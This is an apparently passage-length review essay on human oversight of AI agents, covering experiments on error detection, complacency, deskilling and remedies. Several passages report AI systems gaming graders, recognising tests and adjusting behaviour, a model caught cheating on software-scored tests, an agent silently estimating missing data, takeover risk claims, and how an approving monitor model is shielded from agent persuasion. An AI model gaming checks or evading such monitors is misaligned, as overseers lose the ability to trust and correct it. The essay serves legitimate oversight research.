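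In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once: ordering a pizza, listing tuna recipes from a website, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Among the completed attempts, the person and agent together made mistakes in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

The errors were small but changed the result. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the aquarium's youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right total. Another error was in the agent's record, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and one participant believed it. Other gaps were matters of judgment more than errors, such as which price to use when the aquarium's price changed from day to day. The three people who noticed the changes disagreed about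 whether to use, for example, the average or the weekend price, and they couldn't have learned which was right from any record of the agent's steps.

Participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread one page, so a record that makes the plan clear may reassure a reviewer without helping her find the mistake.

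Looking for outside evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people on difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

In their first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with the AI, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the AI's 75%. Each participant saw one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) answered it correctly. Random guessing would have done better on those questions, though much worse on the rest. The 38% also overstates how well people caught the AI's mistakes, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued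 for it. In 40 cases the person caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it said. That method depends on the AI being inconsistent, and a better AI may make mistakes without contradicting itself.

The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read the AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Their final answers were 73% to 74% accurate, so they would have done about as well by accepting every AI answer without checking it. After their research they were more confident in the AI's answers than before, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If a website supported one of the AI's claims, participants may have taken it as support for the whole answer.

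Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and were 73% accurate. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that reading the AI's answer first does harm, but their results do show that some people could answer such questions.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who talked to an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people answered factual questions correctly less often if they had talked to the AI for more than one turn. They think many participants trusted themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the AI when they didn't. This works well as long as people can answer some questions that the AI can't, but the advantage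 shrinks as models can answer more of them.

### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

Mistakes were common in all of these experiments. When an agent is almost always right, people may stop checking its work. This drop in checking after a system has worked well for a while is called automation complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) was the first study to measure its effect on performance. In the study, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

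After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed. But when people only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught them very efficiently whether or not the system was steady. So complacency seems to depend on having something else to do. That is a serious limit on the finding, but it gives little reassurance to companies that use agents, because people delegate work in order to do something else. Several participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running and come back later. The experiment is also better evidence about steady reliability than about high reliability, since the steady group included people whose system always had low reliability.

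*Looks Fine to Me* reports evidence of the same process with coding agents, which Dissanayake and colleagues call suggestive. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they did one task with correct code in between. If one success is enough to make people relax, an agent that rarely fails visibly will rarely put its reviewers on guard. However, the 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, and across the whole experiment participants did no better after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%).

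Other experiments have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied people who searched for targets in a mock baggage check. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed four times as large a share of the targets, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The article *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a similar effect among experts, from a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. Participants missed 30% of cancers when the scans came up in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a set of scans where cancer was common.

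People can miss a much larger share of targets when the targets are extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing an airport-security game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If a billing agent erred once in 1,000 changes, its errors would be as rare as the items in that second group, and each particular kind of error, such as a double charge, would be rarer still.

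Customers usually still benefit when errors become rarer, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. In the mock baggage check, targets became 50 times rarer and people missed four times as large a share, so about twelve times fewer got through. In the game, however, a rarer item could get past players slightly more often. An item that appears in 1% of bags and is missed 8% of the time gets past them in 8 bags out of 10,000, while one that appears in 0.15% of bags and is missed 73% of the time gets past them in 11. The rarest items may have been harder to recognise for other reasons, so this comparison shows only that the benefit of rarity could disappear, not that it usually does.

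Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and not every experiment finds that they do. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that searchers get used to answering "nothing there" and press the button too quickly. When people could correct their last answer, they caught many of their mistakes. A programmer can usually reopen a change she has just approved, so such slips should matter less in code review. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices did not miss rarer lesions more often, perhaps because the task was easy.

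The newest explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in miss rates between targets that appeared 10% of the time and targets that appeared 50% of the time. If that also holds for code, a reviewer who reads hundreds of correct changes in a row will miss errors because her mind wanders. But finding a letter takes a few seconds and no reasoning, whereas finding a billing error may require her to work out what the code should have done.

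Reviewers may also check less because it makes sense to. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which looked for errors in drafts about companies' accounts. Its instructions set the time needed to check a line at three minutes and the time lost to a missed error at ten hours. With those figures, checking all nine lines of a draft saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything in 96% of cases, and it switched from checking nothing to checking everything at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%.

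Its detection rate was 100% when it checked every line and zero when it checked none. People are unlikely to switch so sharply between the two, but they have the same incentive, and some of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* said they checked less because the tasks felt unimportant. A manager who sees reviewers approve everything from a very reliable agent can't tell from that alone whether they have become complacent or correctly decided that checking isn't worth the time.

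### Aids that raised detection, and what they cost

Many proposed remedies give the reviewer a better view of the agent's work. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of the agent's record: a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. They also liked the list best on average, but took about 525 seconds per task with it, compared with 390 for each of the others. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

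The researchers then built a new display around the list and tested it against the original record. People finished each task slightly faster with the new display (221 seconds instead of 233), especially when they correctly rejected a wrong answer (230 instead of 271). Their accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, but with 12 participants that difference could easily be due to chance.

Judging by the figures, the new display didn't help people catch more errors. They rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and the whole improvement came from two correct answers that they had wrongly rejected with the old display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Some people found the new display hard to learn, and the researchers suspect that its green check marks encouraged false confidence. The marks were based on the agent's own assessment of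 what it had done, so they could be wrong when the agent had made a mistake.

Recchia and colleagues tried to weaken confirmation bias by showing half the people in their first experiment an argument for each of the two possible answers. These people were more accurate when the AI was wrong. Overall, they were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, but the main statistical test showed no reliable benefit. The probabilities they gave were less accurate on average, partly because they trusted the AI less in the many cases where it was right. In the second experiment, the researchers gave half the freelancers a list of questions the AI had written for them to investigate. The list didn't help, and in the first wave of participants, those who had it did slightly worse (72% against 74%). Experts judged only about 40% of the AI's questions useful.

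Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which it reduced over-reliance. But the person has to do the task herself first, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. It may also make her stubborn, as it perhaps did with the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' studies. Explanations of the AI's answer can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task.

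Making corrections easier should help too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

The most promising way to help people catch rare targets is to make the targets seem less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the real searches. They then added 50 extra searches to every 250 real ones, and told the students after each extra search whether it had contained a target. Some students did the extra searches in a single block, and half of those searches contained a target. For the other students, the extra searches were scattered among the real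 ones and all contained a target. Both versions raised detection in the real searches, and false alarms stayed rare.

The benefit required extra searches, and the students also took longer in the real ones to decide that nothing was there, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the extra searches helped mainly with whichever kind appeared in them more often. Airports already do something similar by inserting fake weapons into images of passengers' bags.

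A software company could likewise plant known errors in its reviewers' queue to measure how many they catch. It would have to keep these errors from reaching customers, and it could only plant the kinds it had thought of. Reviewers who kept finding planted double charges might get better at spotting those but no better at noticing that a change had altered closed accounts.

The results from other laboratories are less consistent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to improve the detection of rare targets, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also led to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each scan. Becker and colleagues add that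 it didn't help to show searchers which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Higher rewards for finding rare targets improve detection, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity affected people more strongly than reward.

### From planted errors to real ones

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) criticize controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. But researchers have good reason to plant errors, because they then know exactly how many there are to find. Without planted errors, an experiment would also need to be very large. If an agent errs once in 1,000 changes, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 changes to see 30 errors.

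But planting errors makes them common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. One participant said the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Programmers at the billing company would have far less reason to expect a trap, so they might do worse than the participants. They might also do better, because they know their own code and would have to deal with angry customers, whereas nothing bad happened to participants who missed an error. But when Recchia and colleagues offered 39 of their freelancers $15 for nearly every correct answer, those freelancers still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after doing their research.

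Short sessions miss most of the changes in how people check an agent's work over time. A person who works with the same agent for a year may stop checking its work, or may learn where it tends to go wrong and check there. The longest of these experiments lasted several weeks, and its participants never saw the AI improve.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments, with no planted errors, in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors the team's subordinate agents made. These figures aren't comparable with the 39% for silent errors in code, because the agents also caught many errors themselves, and errors that everyone missed can't be counted. The agents tended to find problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

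## The safety argument: losing oversight where errors are hardest to see

Planted errors show how much reviewers miss on a given day. People who make the safety argument for keeping humans involved worry more about the trend. They think that the progress that makes agents reliable also weakens the people who are supposed to notice when agents fail. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers find visible errors first and train them away, so the errors that remain are disproportionately silent.
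2. A good record leads people to stop checking.
3. People who stop doing the work lose the skill to judge it.
4. Approvals from inattentive people become training signals, which reward agents for work that looks right.

If all four are true, the billing company's programmers will be least able to catch errors when the remaining errors are hardest to see.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described these worries about attention and skill in industrial plants and aircraft, long before AI agents. Engineers consider operators unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave the operators the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. By then the operators may have spent months watching screens. They are out of practice and have lost their feel for what the plant is doing, yet an unusual fault takes more skill to handle than normal running does. Bainbridge added that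 automated plants at the time relied on people who had learned their skills by running the plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. In 2017 Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, wrote that, as a general rule, the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and to be able to take over.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) raised a similar concern about AI agents in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints, and they argue that risks to people grow with the control a user gives up. They based this argument on descriptions of agents from research, marketing and news, which they used to work out how more autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, efficiency and safety. They did not measure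 how often agents caused harm. Their reasoning shows why the same error can do more damage when an agent has more freedom, but it does not show that total risk rises when an agent becomes both freer and more reliable.

In 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of agents erodes the attention and skill needed to supervise them. They also suggested that poor oversight could feed back into training.

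### Whether the remaining errors are silent

In the earlier example, a new version removed all of an agent's 50 visible errors and none of its 50 silent ones. Milder assumptions lead to a similar result. If each version removes 80% of the visible errors and 30% of the silent ones, about 17 silent errors and almost no visible ones remain after three versions. The total is far lower, but crashes and failed tests no longer alert the programmers to the errors that remain.

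This premise rests mainly on the argument that developers can fix only the errors they find, and that visible errors are easier to find. Mitchell and colleagues also cite one result consistent with it. Yin and colleagues found that efforts to improve models' reasoning made "tool hallucination" worse, which includes making up tools and misreporting what real tools returned. Such errors can look plausible to a reviewer.

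Bainbridge described an older version of the problem, in which an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The agent that couldn't find an aquarium's youth price made its failure harder to notice by estimating one instead of leaving a blank.

However, training can remove silent errors too. Developers can score an agent against answers it has never seen, or train it on what they learn from customers' complaints. Where software can check the whole result, as with a formal mathematical proof, it will catch any error in the reasoning. Silent errors seem most likely to remain in work whose faults take months to appear or depend on wishes nobody wrote down.

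### Whether people stop checking

Experiments support the claim that people check less after a system has worked well, at least when they have something else to do. Bainbridge doubted that a company could solve this by having someone do nothing but watch. She cited vigilance research from 1950 that found even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. In the flight simulator described earlier, people who only had to monitor did very well, but malfunctions were common. A programmer watching an agent that makes one error in 1,000 changes would rarely see one, which is closer to the situation Bainbridge described.

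Giving the operator a required task doesn't guarantee attention either. Plants required operators to keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" requires even less attention. An alarm would relieve the operator of watching, but then somebody would have to notice when the alarm fails.

Of the four premises, this one has the longest experimental record, although checking a very reliable agent less can also be the right decision.

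### Whether skill fades

The evidence on skill concerns two different dangers. An experienced programmer may lose an ability she has, and a beginner may never acquire it.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, which in late 2021 introduced an AI system that helps doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors then performed some examinations with the system and some without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had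 performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Zhou points out that the patients differed and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, which makes the drop more striking. But the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

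A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
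|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors performed about as well at the end as at the start. They had neither lost skill nor kept the gains they had made with the AI. The experienced doctors hardly changed in any phase. Perhaps they had little to lose because they never relied on the AI much.

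Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so deskilling may fade once people work alone again. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to the billing company, whose programmers would use the agent every day and have to judge its work in the same week. The two studies also conflict less than they appear to, because their ranges overlap. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth, while the range for the Polish doctors is a fall of 11% to 47%.

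Neither study measured how well doctors notice what the AI has missed while it is running, which is the ability oversight most needs. Zhou and Pedersen and colleagues both mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the AI was on. Less eye movement would make doctors more likely to overlook what the AI missed, but it doesn't show how often they do.

For beginners, there is more evidence from controlled experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, and the AI group was not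 significantly faster on the tasks.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided programmers learned this by running into more errors and fixing them. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter a lot. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the two who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the difference may come more from the people than from the method.

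That assistant was a chatbot, whereas *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits code directly. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe, either with the agent or with a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent group built better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. These students could inspect each edit before accepting it, and the agent summarised what it had done. Reviewing the agent's work therefore left them with less understanding than writing the code did, yet they preferred the agent.

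All the students then had to extend their games without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, but only because they started with better code. After Balepur and colleagues accounted for that, the agent group did worse.

AI assistance doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study session raised students' scores on a later test without AI by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that gain. A smaller gain remained a week later. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews this and other experiments and finds that effects on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive. In the largest trial of its kind that Fan describes, about 1,000 secondary school students practised mathematics. Compared with students without AI, those with an ordinary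 AI tutor solved 48% more problems in practice but scored 17% lower in the exam. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions improved even more in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

Observational studies are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The people who asked may have been weaker solvers to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower skill growth, except among programmers who had qualified for elite contests.

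The premise therefore holds for many beginners who let AI do the work, but the evidence for experts is thin and contradictory. The danger to oversight may appear slowly, because today's experienced reviewers learned to program before agents existed. Fan cautions that no finding so far supports a claim about whole populations, since the experiments are small and the large records of AI use don't measure what people can do alone.

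### When approvals become training signals

Developers commonly train AI models on people's judgements of the models' work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a tired overseer may approve a plan because its explanation reads well. If developers count that approval as a success, training can push the agent towards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review even less likely, so later approvals become less reliable.

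Suppose reviewers approve all correct work, 10% of visible errors and 60% of silent ones. If training replaces a visible error with correct work, approval rises by 90 percentage points. If it replaces the visible error with a silent one, approval still rises by 50 points. If the reviewers get tired and approve 90% of silent errors, that second gain grows to 80 points, nearly as much as for correct work. On a task where correct work is hard to produce, training may well lead the agent to make silent errors instead. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever behavior raises approval.

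Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility. They have evidence for parts of it but have not observed the whole. Users prefer and trust models that flatter them, and they have given favourable ratings to conversations that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. But those studies did not measure whether declining attention among overseers made the next version of an agent worse. Like the claim about silent errors, this premise rests mainly on argument. It also applies only where developers train on approvals, and many now use automatic tests or other AI models as graders, which avoids the problem of tired reviewers.

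Those graders have weaknesses of their own. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training on human feedback and has joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on the risks of advanced AI. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his warning that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said AI systems can recognise that they are being tested and already adjust to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

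Christiano opened by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. That forecast depends on much more than grading. His narrower point about grading has firmer support, because METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software-scored tests. But that evidence also makes human inattention less central to the problem, since a model can game even an attentive grader if the grader measures the wrong thing.

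### Tools that almost replace people

Human skill and attention matter most when a machine does nearly the whole job and hands the rest to a person. Autor and Manyika (2025) argue in the Atlantic essay *A Better Way to Think About AI* that a tool built to automate a task makes a bad collaborator if it falls short. Because the tool is designed to work without a person's expertise, it does little to keep that expertise in use or support it in an emergency.

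Autor and Manyika's main example is Air France Flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off, as its designers intended. The aircraft could still fly normally, but the startled pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand and faced at least 19 warning and caution messages. They put the plane into a stall and never recovered. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying, so if it fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls.

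In radiology, one diagnostic AI was more accurate than two-thirds of radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They often overruled it when it was confident and followed it when it was unsure. The tool gave only its predictions, so radiologists who disagreed with it could not discuss the case with it as they could with another doctor.

Autor and Manyika accept that fading skill does no harm if the automation is flawless, or if its failures don't create an emergency that people must resolve at once. The second exception covers much office work. Unlike the pilots, a programmer who learns of a double charge has hours to relearn the code, but billing errors are harder to notice than to fix.

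Young and Stanton, in *To automate or not to automate advocating the cliff edge principle*, propose holding automation back in safety-critical work until it can take over a task completely. Someone who expects reliable agents to make collaboration unnecessary could accept that principle, because it is meant to avoid the long period when people are still needed but agents are good enough to put them out of practice. But companies would have trouble following it, because letting an agent do part of the work is largely how they learn whether it can take over.

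### Replies

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, will remove the need for oversight, as some people expect. They argue that this would take advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people would reproduce the problem. They also argue that perfect agents are neither realistic nor desirable, but this does little to show that people are needed, because an imperfect agent may still do better without one. The more serious difficulty is knowing whether alignment has worked. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for gaming will help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even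 odds of letting people control superintelligence. An aligned agent could also still make honest mistakes, such as misreading a tax rule while trying to get the right refund.

Another reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues object that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes a long series of actions that the person has to follow. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Some adaptation seems possible, since students learned well from hints and the Norwegian doctors kept their skills. But people don't reliably choose the habits that protect them. The students who understood their code least still preferred the agent, and in the experiment on silent errors described earlier, frequent users of agents caught no more errors than other people.

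AI reviewers are a stronger alternative, because they don't get bored or forget how to program. They would largely remove the problems of attention and skill. What they can do about silent errors depends on whether they miss the same errors as the agent and as one another. If a first reviewer misses a share m₁ of errors, the share that gets past two reviewers is

$$m_1 \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})$$

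Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of the agent's errors. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If the second misses 60% of the errors the first missed, 6% get past both. A programmer who catches 40% of the errors the first AI missed would then be as useful as the second AI, even if she catches far fewer errors overall.

Models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were mostly exam-style questions, and a model told to look for faults may make different mistakes. Still, a company can't assume that a second model is an independent check.

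Human reviewers may miss different errors than AI reviewers do, as in the X-ray experiments, where the person looked for results that made no physical sense. That advantage lasts only while the person knows enough physics, so the loss of skill still matters even with AI review. Training an agent against an AI reviewer would also reward any errors that reviewer misses.

The hardest objection for supporters of human oversight to answer shares most of their premises. If reviewers catch few silent errors and get worse with time, keeping a reviewer gives false comfort. Bainbridge came close to this view when she wrote that a person who must check decisions a computer makes better and faster has "an impossible task". False comfort can be expensive if it leads a company to drop other precautions. If an agent errs on 1% of changes, and the cautious release described earlier cuts the loss from each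 faulty change from $10,000 to $500, errors cost the company an average of $5 per change. If the manager drops that precaution because a programmer now signs off on everything, and she catches 20% of the errors, the average loss rises to $80 per change, plus $50 for her time.

This is a good reason to measure what a person catches before counting her as a safeguard. It doesn't show that the agent is safe without her. It also applies mainly to routine approval, because a person who catches no errors in advance may still be able to stop the agent after the first complaint.

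### Remedies and their tests

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and recommend combining several. Some make the overseer think, for instance by asking her to record her own view before she sees the agent's. Others measure her attention, by planting known errors or by tracking whether she approves work faster as it gets more complicated. Companies could also rotate people between tasks, schedule breaks, have people regularly work without AI, and prevent them from reviewing work whose approval benefits them. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research in other fields to argue for these measures, but do not test them in the paper.

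| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Reduced over-reliance in experiments, but the person does much of the task herself |
| Planted errors | Extra targets with feedback raised detection in letter searches; results for X-ray images and similar tasks are mixed |
| Hints instead of complete answers | No detectable loss of skill in a trial with about 1,000 students |
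| Regular work without AI | Indirect: Norwegian doctors found as many growths after AI was removed as before they had it |
| Rotation and breaks | Argued from research on fatigue; Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with overseers of agents |

Bainbridge warned that if engineers plant errors by artificially making the machine fail more often, operators will stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made every decision and also had to check the computer. A company might avoid this loss of trust by telling reviewers that it plants errors and revealing each one afterwards, so that they don't blame the agent. Mitchell and colleagues add that close monitoring of overseers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge employees' performance. A reviewer who knows the company tracks her review time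 can also leave the page open while she does something else.

Making people think harder doesn't always help either. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which those given only prompts to reflect on their work revised it less often than those given direct instructions, and a mixture of the two worked best. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback that made people attend to their own thinking reduced how much of it they handed over to AI assistants.

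Bainbridge suggested that operators stay in practice by running the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or by using a simulator if that was impractical. The billing company could similarly have its programmers write one change in twenty themselves. A simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses. She also expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice from real failures. A manager would have to pay for that training when the agent's record made it seem least necessary.

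## Records and surveys of agents in everyday use

How much practice the billing company's programmers get depends on what they still do once the agent works well. Companies that sell or use agents record how often people approve an agent's actions, interrupt it, correct it and review its work. These records can show whether people become less involved as agents improve. They are less useful for judging whether people were right to do so, because hardly anyone repeats the same job with a different amount of human involvement.

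### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user turned the questions off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and through the company's public programming interface. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

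The two trends are consistent, because someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to stop it to change anything. A billing programmer who used to click "approve" forty times might now watch the agent work and stop it once, when it opens the closed accounts. She would review less but keep some oversight. However, even experienced users let about nine turns in ten run to the end, and the records don't show whether they were watching.

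Experience may not have caused all the difference. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session, which would leave a group that trusted it from the start. Others may have turned off the questions because they found them annoying.

Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so most use was still a quick exchange. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic points to METR's 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but an agent that fails at half of its five-hour jobs gives users good reason to supervise it.

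From August to December 2025, Anthropic's engineers went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Someone who expects collaboration to end would predict this decline. It may have been even steeper for any given kind of task, because people tend to give a better agent harder work, which needs more intervention.

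### Replacing permission requests with an automated check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which first described the company's alternative to permission requests, reported that users were accepting 93% of the requests. By August 2026 they were accepting 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests probably concerned harmless commands, so a careful user would also have accepted nearly all of them. But many users were avoiding requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of shell command.

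In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval. Riskier actions, such as running shell commands or changing files elsewhere, first go through a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve something dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

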